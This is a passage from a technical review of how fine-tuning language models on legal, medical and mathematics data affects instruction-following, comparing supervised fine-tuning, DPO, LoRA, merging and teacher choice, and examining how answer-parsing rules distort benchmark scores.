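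This may still be consistent with the finding by Hewitt and colleagues that their models did best on general requests after training on mathematics. AlpacaEval measures which of two answers is better, while IFEval measures whether an answer meets exact demands. A model trained on mathematics could answer most requests sensibly and still break many of those demands, much as the response-only model did with its semicolons.

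### The same task in different words

A fine-tuned model might also depend on the exact wording of its training prompts. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tested this with Llama3-8B and with versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on one task, such as summarising articles or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and tested it on that task with three kinds of prompt. One kept the training format, which for summaries put the labels "### Input:" and "### Summary:" around the article. Another used a full sentence to ask for the summary. The last gave the article with no labels or instruction. Every prompt included four worked examples.

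Versions of OLMo from early in pretraining did much better with the training format than with the others. In later versions, and in Llama3-8B, the full-sentence instruction worked about as well as the training format, and the bare article did worst. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning taught the models how to format a response and did not harm their ability to follow instructions, which improved with more pretraining.

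That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the models were still doing the task they had trained on and the worked examples showed them what kind of answer to give. When Sun and Dredze gave writing tasks to models trained to choose labels, the OLMo models lost an average of 61.4 per cent of their starting score and Llama3-8B lost 61.0 per cent.

### Why training on poems and training on labels have different effects

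The mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" was older than Llama 2 and had a different design. These differences cannot fully explain the result, because Llama-2-7B, one of the two models in the poetry experiment, also lost almost all of its writing score when Yang and colleagues trained it to choose labels. Sun and Dredze found that label training harmed writing at every stage of pretraining they tested.

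The number of training updates looks similar too. Hewitt and colleagues made roughly 80 to 320 updates, using 1,000 examples, 64 per update, and 5 to 20 passes through the data. Most of mT5's trivia answers were already "True" or "False" after 300 updates of the same batch size, though each update may have changed the model by a different amount. A more important difference may be that Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best answers to 56 general requests. A developer who chose it by scores on a medical exam might get a model that handles general requests less well, but none of these studies tested that.

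There is more evidence that the variety of the training answers matters. Poems and worked solutions vary in wording and length, while true-or-false answers do not. Chess games fall in between because most start with one of a few moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly why the chess models kept writing chess, but they did not test the idea, and chess notation also differs from ordinary language in other ways.

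*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that points in a similar direction. It fine-tuned 12 pretrained-only models on ten training sets. Data from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that mostly have short answers, lowered scores on most tests, while general conversations usually raised them and code helped on a fairly wide range. The average length of the training texts predicted the results only modestly. How predictable the starting model found the text was a better guide, and more predictable data was associated with larger gains. These are correlations across training sets that differ in many ways, and none of these studies varied the range of answers while keeping everything else the same.

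The effect of training may also depend on how closely a new request resembles the training requests. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics problems answered very similar requests in the style and notation of its training data. For most other requests, the training showed only in the ending, where the model added four hash signs and a whole number, as in the training solutions. Training can still affect answers to dissimilar requests, as it did with mT5, whose training passages have little in common with trivia questions. But if the pattern holds for domain fine-tuning, a medical model is most likely to fall back on its training format when it gets a medical exam question, even if it answers a request for a recipe well.

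## Seven models fine-tuned on legal and medical data

Most of the models trained on poems, recipes or code had little ability to follow instructions before that training. Thede and colleagues studied seven models that were already instruction-tuned, from three families: Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion).

Each of the seven models was fine-tuned separately on legal and on medical data. Each training set had about 60,000 requests with answers, half from the field and half general. The legal half included questions about case law and documents to summarise, and the medical half included flashcards, open questions and short classification tasks. The general half covered chat, coding, reasoning and news, and was meant to preserve the models' broader abilities. Every model went through its data once, at a low learning rate and with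 the same settings.

The results are changes relative to the starting model:

relative change = (score after training − score before) / score before

If a model passes 80 per cent of a test's prompts before training and 69.2 per cent afterwards, it has lost 10.8 percentage points, a relative change of −13.5 per cent. The same loss in points is a larger relative loss for a model that started lower, so measuring relative change makes strong models look more stable than weak ones, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge.

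### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning, the kind described so far, teaches a model to imitate one answer to each request. Thede and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

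Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a fixed copy of the starting model gives the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in these runs, controls how strongly a given change in probability affects the loss.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes each token of a 200-token better answer about 5 per cent more likely and leaves the worse answer unchanged. These small changes add up to a bracket of 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. Further changes reduce the loss by less and less, so training pushes the model less once it clearly favours the better answer more than the starting model did. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare the model with the starting model, so it keeps pushing towards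 the exact words of the training answer, however far they are from the way the model used to write.

The DPO training sets contained about 126,000 pairs, 40 per cent of them legal or medical. Thede and colleagues tried DPO both on its own and after supervised fine-tuning.

### Ability, habit and execution

The CapTrack test suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted ideally, such as recall facts, solve mathematics problems and reason. WILL covers what it does when the prompt leaves the choice open, such as how long its answers are and when it refuses. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, including those in IFEval, requests for valid JSON, and conditions set earlier in a conversation.

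A legal model might be asked how long a person in England has to sue over an ordinary breach of contract, which is six years. If training has erased that fact, the failure belongs to CAN, and rewording the question will not help. If the model replies "Six years" without explaining when the period begins, that may only be a habit of brevity. Such a habit belongs to WILL, and asking for the starting date could be enough to fix it. If the user asks for JSON and the model writes a sentence, the failure belongs to HOW, and a clearer instruction or a worked example might help if the model can still write JSON.

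However, rewording the prompt depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. If a model has started giving shorter answers, asking for longer ones works only if it still does what the prompt asks. Damage to HOW can therefore make a change in WILL harder to undo.

CAN is also hard to measure because nobody knows the ideal prompt. Thede and colleagues used fixed prompts but scored the answers leniently. If the scoring program could not find a letter in a reply to a multiple-choice question, a language model compared the reply with the correct answer. In a separate test, they required answers to school mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro questions in JSON and counted how many replies met the specification. Together, the two methods come close to separately measuring the two quantities that a strict score multiplies. With lenient scoring, a fall in CAN is less likely to come from unparsed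 answers, though a better prompt might still raise the score.

### Shorter answers and missed instructions

The table gives relative changes, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture. Each figure is an average over the models in a family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (HOW) | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Share of the reference answer's main points covered (WILL) | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
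| Verbosity (WILL) | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis (WILL) | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Llama and Gemma changed their style by similar amounts, but only Llama became much worse at following instructions. Prompting therefore seems a promising way to restore Gemma's longer answers, since the model still followed most instructions, but Thede and colleagues did not try this. They note that many models kept stable CAN scores even though their default behaviour changed a lot, and they interpret this as a change in preferences that left the models' abilities intact.

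The instruction-following figure combines IFEval with FollowBench, where a language model judges whether a reply meets every condition. Fine-tuning largely did not affect simple instructions, such as those about punctuation or capital letters. Llama also lost 9.2 per cent on output-format fidelity, the share of replies in valid JSON with the required fields, while Gemma and Qwen lost little. This loss occurred mainly in small and medium-sized models. Llama's average covers only an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion one, so if the larger model did not change, the smaller one must have lost about 18 per cent.

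Failures were larger in multi-turn conversations, where scores for keeping to earlier instructions fell by 16.6 per cent for Llama and 10.2 per cent for Gemma. This could mean that a model uses the requested format in one answer but not in the next.

Some declines may not be losses. In one test, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and counted how often models still tried to respond. After fine-tuning, the rate fell by 54.9 per cent for Gemma and 17.5 per cent for Llama because the models refused more often. Refusing is less helpful than pointing out that the question is missing, but arguably better than inventing an answer.

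Some CAN scores fell as well. Knowledge and skills scores fell by 11.3 per cent for Gemma and 4.3 per cent for Llama, mostly because of mathematics and programming, and Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2 per cent. Llama's answers to the reasoning problems also contained fewer steps. Language models often solve such problems better when they write out their working, so part of Llama's apparent loss of ability might come from its habit of answering briefly. Prompting it to show its full working could test this.

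The largest loss CAN reports for Llama, up to 29.4 per cent, was on questions in other languages. A model can do worse on these questions even when its scores on the usual tests barely change. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 per cent higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 per cent higher on IFEval, but 16.4 per cent lower on the multilingual tests.

### How much DPO repaired

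When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, Llama's loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. Its coverage of the reference answers' main points went from 14.1 per cent below the starting model to 4.8 per cent above it. Recovery was only partial in multi-turn conversations.

In these runs, DPO kept the starting model as its reference. Wherever supervised fine-tuning had weakened a preference for better answers, the loss was high, and DPO pushed the model to restore that preference. That may explain part of the recovery, but DPO also changed the model's parameters using another 126,000 examples, so it could have taught the model to follow instructions again. The recovered score therefore doesn't show that the ability survived supervised fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues also say some recovered scores may reflect superficial changes such as padding.

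DPO alone caused less drift than supervised fine-tuning. Its learning rate was five times lower in the main runs, which could have explained the difference, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same learning rate, batch size, number of examples and proportion of legal data. The average loss was still about 2.5 per cent with DPO, compared with up to 12.7 per cent with supervised fine-tuning.

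On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning and classification tasks, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in five of the seven models, so its advantage did not come from learning less law, at least in the main runs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 15.4 per cent with DPO and 9.6 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 4.9 per cent with DPO and nothing with supervised fine-tuning. But DPO also had drawbacks, including losses of around 9 per cent on multilingual tests and, for Llama, a 7.1 per cent worse score for refusing unsafe requests.

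Thede and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on three of the models. Average drift was about 4 per cent, comparable to the drift with DPO, but Llama lost more in instruction-following and output format. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always protect instruction-following, even though it did in the mathematics experiment by Huan and colleagues.

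### Medical gains that may be partly about labels

Medical training produced the same general pattern. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift in general abilities, while DPO caused less and repaired some of the damage.

The effect on medical tasks was much more erratic. In one test, PubMed Causal, the model reads a passage of biomedical text and chooses one of four labels for the relationship it describes, such as "causative" or "no relationship". Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores of all seven models, by between 15 and 350 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma gained the most, with its score rising to about 4.5 times its original level. Since scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started below 22.3 per cent, which is worse than picking labels at random. It probably misinterpreted the labels or had a strong bias towards a wrong one. The medical training mixture included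 tasks of this type, so much of the gain may have come from learning how to use the labels rather than from new medical knowledge.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on this test rose 17 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but fell to 49 per cent below its starting level after subsequent DPO. On another labelling test, which separates strong medical advice from weak advice and no advice, its score was 34 per cent below its starting level after supervised fine-tuning and 35 per cent above it after DPO. Swings this large and inconsistent seem more likely to reflect changes in how readily the model chooses each label than gains and losses of medical knowledge.

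Thede and colleagues also had a language model compare free-text answers to the public's medical questions from AskDocs. After supervised fine-tuning, the judge chose the specialised model's answer over the starting model's in only 9 to 42 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. After subsequent DPO, the range was 59 to 87 per cent. Improvement was expected because the DPO data contained preferences from AskDocs. The low figures before DPO could partly reflect length, since supervised fine-tuning tended to shorten answers and language-model judges tend to favour longer ones.

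### One set of rephrased questions

CapTrack includes a test of sensitivity to wording. Thede and colleagues had another language model, Llama Maverick, rewrite questions from MMLU-Pro and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rewrites kept the meaning and the required answer format. Every model received the same rewritten questions before and after fine-tuning.

Thede and colleagues report that robustness suffered most on other languages and unfamiliar types of question. Rephrasing was not among the main weaknesses, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that fine-tuning on mixed data does not make a model depend heavily on one exact phrasing.

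The measure cannot isolate the effect of wording, however. It compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy on rewritten questions with the starting model's accuracy on the same questions. Suppose the starting model scores 60 per cent on the original questions and 58 on the rewritten ones, while the fine-tuned model scores 54 and 52. The rewritten score has fallen by about 10 per cent, but rewriting costs each model the same two points, so the fine-tuned model is no more sensitive to wording than before. To measure sensitivity, one would subtract the starting model's change under rewording from the fine-tuned model's change:

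effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity = (52 − 54) − (58 − 60) = 0

The test also used rewrites that preserved the output requirements. It did not include a search for a prompt that would suit the fine-tuned model better, so it cannot show how much a carefully chosen wording might recover.

### General data caused similar drift

Any further training, not just training on legal data, might weaken instruction-following. To check, Thede and colleagues trained the three medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters) on equal amounts of general data, with the same settings as in the legal runs. The data came from Tulu 3, a large public collection for instruction tuning and preference training.

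Training on general data was not consistently better than training on legal data. After general training, the models followed instructions slightly less well but kept to the output format better. Their mathematics and reasoning declined slightly more, but they handled rephrased questions better. Some individual models did better after general training and others after legal training.

The legal mixture was already half general data, which would make the two conditions more alike. Thede and colleagues partly addressed this objection by removing the general examples from the legal mixture while keeping the amount of training fixed. The results were again mixed, and in some cases the general examples made the drift in default behaviour and execution worse. Neither all-legal, half-legal nor all-general data reliably protected the models.

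This seems to conflict with the work of Zhang and colleagues, whose Mistral model scored much higher on IFEval when half of its training examples were general. But Mistral had only been pretrained, so general examples could teach it something new. The models in CapTrack had already had extensive instruction tuning from their developers, so a new set of answers may replace some well-practised behaviour with another style, whatever the topic. The mathematics experiment by Huan and colleagues supports this explanation, since only imitation lowered IFEval scores there.

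The control covers only one field and three models, so it does not prove that the subject matter is irrelevant. Its training sets also have more varied answers than many specialised ones do, and a narrow set of exam questions with lettered answers could harm instruction-following more than either the legal or the general mixture. Still, anyone who blames specialisation for a loss should compare the specialised model with both the starting model and a copy of it trained on the same amount of general data.

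### Blending models and restricting the update

If drift comes from changing the parameters, a developer could try changing them less. Merging does this after training. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of each parameter:

merged parameter = (1 − α) × starting value + α × fine-tuned value

The merged model is the starting model when α is 0 and the fine-tuned model when α is 1. Thede and colleagues mainly used a variant called TIES, which keeps only the largest changes, and varied the weight of the fine-tuned model. Lowering that weight reduced drift in other abilities almost evenly, but it also lost some of the gain in legal performance. Other merging methods gave the same trade-off in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

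*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* reports more favourable results for merging. Its clinical model scored 22.4 per cent on IFEval, and merging it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised this to 51.7 per cent, close to the instruction-tuned model's 52.5. The merged model averaged 69.7 per cent on medical tests, slightly above the clinical model's 69.0 and the instruction-tuned model's 68.5.

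The clinical model's developers, however, had built it from a pretrained-only version of Llama, so merging added instruction tuning that it had never had. The clinical and instruction-tuned models also differed by only half a point on the medical tests, so any trade-off would be hard to see. The researchers chose the blend by its results on the same benchmarks, which probably makes it look somewhat better than it is.

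Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the changes that training can make to a model. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a table and trains two much thinner ones, whose product is added to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 trains one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

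In the legal experiments, higher ranks improved legal performance and increased drift, much as a higher merging weight did. Higher learning rates had the same effect at every rank. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on the original one. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made that drop smaller, but the model learned less or more slowly. At almost every strength, the penalty gave a better balance than the alternatives, so the drop that accompanies a given gain can differ between methods.

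LoRA's reputation for causing less forgetting may come largely from how researchers choose the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces a 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but only when each method uses just its best learning rate for the new task. When the comparison includes lower rates, some version of full fine-tuning always learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

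### Letting the starting model write the final answer

The losses in CapTrack are smaller than in some other studies. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested popular open-weight specialised models and found that mathematics models had lost 26 per cent of their starting IFEval scores and coding models 40 per cent. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also found larger IFEval losses in their medical models. The single pass through the data and the low learning rate probably limited the losses in CapTrack, since Thede and colleagues' own LoRA runs drifted more at higher learning rates. The general half of the training data may have mattered less, because removing it gave mixed results.

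Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves both models unchanged. The specialised model answers first. The starting model then receives the original request and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for eight pairs of models in each field. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

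| Field and test | Starting model | Specialised model | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics: IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding: IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |

The method also works when a single request needs both domain skill and instruction-following. For example, one mathematics problem required a reply entirely in lowercase. The specialised model found the right answer but wrote a capital R, which the starting model changed to lowercase while keeping the answer. Small starting models were less reliable and often returned only the final answer, leaving out the required words or sections.

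Running two models takes more compute than running one, but the method avoids much of the trade-off of merging and LoRA by relying on the starting model to follow instructions. The recovered IFEval scores therefore don't show whether the specialised model could still have followed those instructions if prompted differently.

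## Six medical models that gained exam marks and lost instruction-following

Half of each training mixture in CapTrack was general data, and most losses were modest. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on medical data alone, and four lost between 17 and 32 points on IFEval. Three of the six clearly improved on medical exams, and one of those three kept its IFEval score, so a medical gain does not always come with a loss of instruction-following.

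### Half a million answers from one teacher

The training set has 533,888 examples. About 196,000 are public medical questions, many of them from exams. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote another 314,000 questions, either in the style of the public ones or from clinical guidelines. The remaining 24,000 examples are invented patient cases. Going by the published counts, about 89 per cent of the examples are multiple-choice questions.

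The same model, gpt-oss-120b, also served as the teacher, writing the answers that the six models learned to imitate. It had eight attempts to reach the labelled answer to each multiple-choice question, and the researchers dropped the roughly 8 per cent of questions where it never did. This check removes many wrong answers, but every remaining answer is still in the style of one teacher.

Each starting model kept its own chat template, so an unfamiliar template cannot explain the losses. The model card, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 70B MeditronFO*, lists about 601,000 examples and different scores because it describes an earlier version of the work.

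### IFEval before and after

The IFEval scores below use the test's strictest scoring rule. The last column compares the average length of each model's answers to open-ended medical questions before and after training.

| Starting model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | Learning rate (millionths) | Passes through the data | Answer length after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 |
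| Apertus-70B | 63.4 | 42.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 | 54.7 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 | 41.6 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 | 65.6 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 | 71.9 | 5 | 2 | 2.4 |

Apertus-8B satisfied about 379 of the 541 prompts before medical training and 209 after it. A single IFEval score has a margin of error of about four points, so OLMo's small rise could be chance, and EuroLLM-22B's fall is not much larger than chance could produce. The other four falls are far too large to be chance.

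None of the training settings in the table explains the pattern. Thede and colleagues found more drift at higher learning rates, but Gemma lost 20 points here at the lowest rate. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues chose that rate because Gemma 3 is more sensitive to training settings than the other models, and that sensitivity may partly explain the loss. More passes through the data didn't mean larger losses either, since EuroLLM-22B made two passes and lost much less than EuroLLM-9B in one.

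Longer answers don't appear to explain the decline, although many IFEval prompts limit length. OLMo's answers more than doubled in length without any loss on IFEval, while Gemma's grew by only a sixth. In CapTrack, supervised fine-tuning shortened the answers of Llama and Gemma models, and instruction-following still declined.

The starting models also differed in how they had been taught to follow instructions. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that its model had only supervised fine-tuning. The OLMo version used here had also stopped at that stage. Another round of supervised training might disturb such models less than it disturbs models that went on to preference training or reinforcement learning. But EuroLLM-9B doesn't fit this explanation, because its developers trained it in much the same way and it lost almost 18 points.

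Medical training doesn't have to damage instruction-following this much. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, built on Gemma-3-27B, scores 73.4 per cent on IFEval, close to the 74.7 of the instruction-tuned Gemma. It also outscores that Gemma by an average of 7.3 points across four medical multiple-choice tests, while the version by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gained only 0.6, which is within the margin of error. It is hard to tell what made the difference because Google has not published the training data. The company may, for instance, have mixed in general instructions or repeated part of the instruction tuning afterwards.

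### Changing the teacher

The teacher's style could weaken instruction-following even if every answer were correct. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training a model towards the exact words of an answer makes other wordings less likely, including equally good ones. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives the example of 2+2, where "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct. A teacher that always writes "The answer is 4" makes the model less likely to write the other two, without teaching it any new arithmetic. Training on half a million medical answers could likewise make a model less likely to use the form a prompt asks for.

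Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested this by having a second teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the same questions. They then trained new copies of the two Apertus models on its answers.

| Model | IFEval, starting model (%) | IFEval, gpt-oss-120b as teacher (%) | IFEval, Qwen3.8-27B as teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 | 49.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 63.4 | 42.9 | 49.7 |
| Apertus-70B, repeated training | 63.4 | 41.4 | 49.4 |

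With the new teacher, the smaller model's loss shrank by 10.9 points and the larger one's by 6.8, about a third of the original loss in each case. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, but the repeated runs here differed by at most 1.5 points, much less than the gap between the teachers.

Qwen's answers were longer, so the models trained on them received 68 per cent more updates, yet they lost less instruction-following. The amount of training therefore cannot explain Qwen's advantage. On the medical tests, the two versions of Apertus-8B had practically the same average, 49.8 per cent. Apertus-70B scored 1.9 points lower with Qwen as its teacher, mostly because of PubMedQA, a test about research abstracts. The scoring was strict, so some of that difference may come from the form of the answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues recommend the gpt-oss version to people who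 care most about medical tests and the Qwen version to those who need instruction-following.

Besides writing in different styles, the two teachers may have reasoned differently, made different mistakes and dropped different questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues still attribute part of the loss to gpt-oss-120b's answer style, which seems reasonable because the questions were nearly all the same. As with ProMoT, the better result comes from a different set of parameters, so it doesn't show that the gpt-oss version of Apertus still had the missing ability.

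About two-thirds of the loss remained with either teacher. Imitating any other model may be harmful, and Apertus might have kept more if it had trained on answers closer to its own. Two other experiments suggest this. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 science questions, keeping only correct answers. Answers written by a teacher alone lowered its score on a graduate-level science test by 5.11 per cent, while answers that the teacher and Qwen3-8B produced together raised it by 2.72 per cent. When the teacher was asked to copy Qwen3-8B's style, human readers found the final answers very similar, but the model still forgot a great deal, perhaps because the long reasoning before each answer kept the teacher's style.

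The effect was much larger in *Cortex* (2026), which taught new facts to the model GPT-OSS-20B while making it rehearse other questions to protect its existing abilities. The model scored 75.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, when it rehearsed with answers it had written itself, but 15.9 per cent when the answers came from Gemini 3 Pro. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so lost knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the lower result, and many replies may have been unreadable or otherwise broken. This training differs from domain fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may differ there.

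### What 4,900 unread answers could contain

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested general knowledge on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Each has ten options instead of the four in the original MMLU, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). EuroLLM-22B's score rose from 31.8 to 48.0 per cent after medical training. On its face, this is about 1,950 more correct answers on a test that is mostly not about medicine.

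But the scoring program recognised only "the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets, so it could not read 40.7 per cent of the starting model's replies, or about 4,900 of them. After medical training, it could not read 2.0 per cent, or about 240. Accuracy among readable answers, as calculated earlier, fell from 53.6 to 49.0 per cent. That doesn't prove that the model lost knowledge, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions. The 53.6 per cent covers only the questions where the starting model used the expected phrase, and those may have been easier. On an easy question, a model's reply can end with that phrase, whereas on a hard one it may ramble, stop halfway or reject every option.

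There is some evidence that harder questions produce more unreadable replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave the same model a different prompt, which asked it to end with "Final answer:" and its choice. At most 0.1 per cent of its replies were unreadable on ARC, a school science test, compared with 3.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 per cent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. If the unread replies in the medical study also came mainly from harder questions, the 53.6 per cent figure overstates the starting model's accuracy on the whole test.

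One can calculate limits on each model's share of right answers without reading the missing replies. The starting model was right on 31.8 per cent of all questions if none of its missing replies contained the right answer, and on 72.5 per cent (31.8 + 40.7) if all of them did. For the medical version, the limits are 48.0 and 50.0 per cent. Medical training may therefore have raised the share of right answers by as much as 18.2 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 24.5.

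Whether medical training brought a real gain or a real loss depends on what share of the starting model's unread replies were right. It was a gain if the share was below about 40 per cent and a loss if it was above about 45 per cent. Lucky guessing matters little on this test. Even if all the newly readable answers were random choices among ten options, they would add only about four points.

Scores from EuroLLM's developers suggest that the true change was small. They had three language models judge the written answers instead of searching for a phrase, and the instruction-tuned model scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The model would reach that score in the medical study if about 47 per cent of its unread replies were right, just above the level at which a gain turns into a loss. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups must differ in more than how answers are read. The same judges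 gave Apertus-70B 41.9 per cent, less than the 43.2 per cent it received from the strict program in the medical study.

It is also unusual for so many replies to be unreadable. *ABCD* (2026) searched for nearly the same phrase on MMLU-Pro and found it in more than 95 per cent of replies from most models. The usual prompt includes an instruction to finish with the phrase, as in the multilingual version reproduced in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025). EuroLLM-22B did not follow that instruction in four replies out of ten, but when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked for "Final answer:" instead, only 3.0 per cent of its replies were unreadable. Their program also accepted a wider range of text after the phrase, so not all of the difference comes from the prompt.

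The six models look different when judged by accuracy among readable answers than by their scores. The figures below are percentages from before and after medical training.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Unparsed answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 31.8 → 48.0 | 40.7 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 49.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 27.6 → 31.1 | 23.3 → 11.8 | 36.0 → 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 41.8 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 3.9 | 44.4 → 46.9 |
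| Apertus-8B | 34.2 → 34.5 | 11.9 → 10.1 | 38.8 → 38.4 |
| Apertus-70B | 43.2 → 41.1 | 13.8 → 5.3 | 50.1 → 43.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.3 → 62.9 | 1.5 → 3.8 | 66.3 → 65.4 |

The score rose in four models, but accuracy among readable answers rose only in OLMo. Apertus-70B is the most worrying case because its score fell even though far more of its answers became readable. Its limits still overlap (43.2 to 57.0 per cent before training, 41.1 to 46.4 after), so even here the figures do not prove that it gave fewer right answers.

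Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC science questions, without having the models write replies. Like Yang and colleagues, they took the option to which a model assigned the highest probability, though they first corrected for length. This method gives an answer to every question without any parsing, and both Apertus models' scores still fell by about ten points, from roughly 54 to 44 per cent.

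The ten-point fall is better evidence of lost ability than the MMLU-Pro scores, but it isn't conclusive, because comparing answer probabilities underestimates what models can do. Across the 36 models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested, the average score on ARC-Challenge was 46.3 per cent when a program compared probabilities and 76.2 per cent when the models wrote out their answers. Medical training may have changed the probability an Apertus model assigns to a bare answer without changing the answer it would reach by working through the question.

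### Reading the medical answers more leniently

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored the same replies to the medical tests twice, with a strict program and a lenient one, so they could do better than calculate limits. The strict program took the letter after the word "Answer", as in "Final Answer: (C)", and counted any reply without one as wrong. The lenient program used that letter if there was one and otherwise looked for other signs of a choice, such as a letter in bold type, a letter alone on the last line, or the option whose text appeared last in the final 400 characters.

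The table shows the average share of answers that the strict program could not parse across four medical tests, and the change in average score, in percentage points, under each program.

| Model | Unparsed before (%) | Unparsed after (%) | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 2.7 | 0.1 | +5.28 | +4.86 |
| Apertus-8B | 1.0 | 0.1 | +3.32 | +3.20 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 6.4 | 0.6 | +4.92 | +1.66 |
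| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.3 | 4.2 | −0.15 | +1.70 |

Under strict scoring, OLMo and Apertus-70B seem to have gained about equally from medical training. Lenient scoring leaves the Apertus gain almost intact but removes two-thirds of OLMo's, because the starting OLMo model had often given the right answer in a form that the strict program could not read. The change in the table implies that lenient scoring added between 3.3 and 3.9 points to the starting model's average, so between half and three-fifths of its unread answers were right. That is about the same as its accuracy on readable answers, which was about 56 per cent.

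For EuroLLM-9B, the correction raises the measured gain instead of lowering it. Medical training made the model's answers harder to parse, especially on PubMedQA, where the unparsed share rose from zero to 7.8 per cent. Its strict score on that test fell by 7.9 points, and right answers that couldn't be parsed could account for nearly all of the drop. Under lenient scoring, its average change over the four tests went from nothing to a gain of 1.70 points, which is larger than the margin of error. A reader using only the strict scores would conclude that OLMo learned a lot of medicine and EuroLLM-9B none, but the two models' lenient gains are almost the same.

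Lenient programs also make mistakes. If a reply to the earlier question about opioid overdose ends with "so give naloxone, not flumazenil," the rule that takes the last option named would record flumazenil and mark a correct reply wrong. It can also give credit to a reply that mentions the right drug last without choosing it. Such errors matter little when only a few per cent of replies reach these last rules, but on MMLU-Pro they could have affected two-fifths of the starting EuroLLM-22B's answers.

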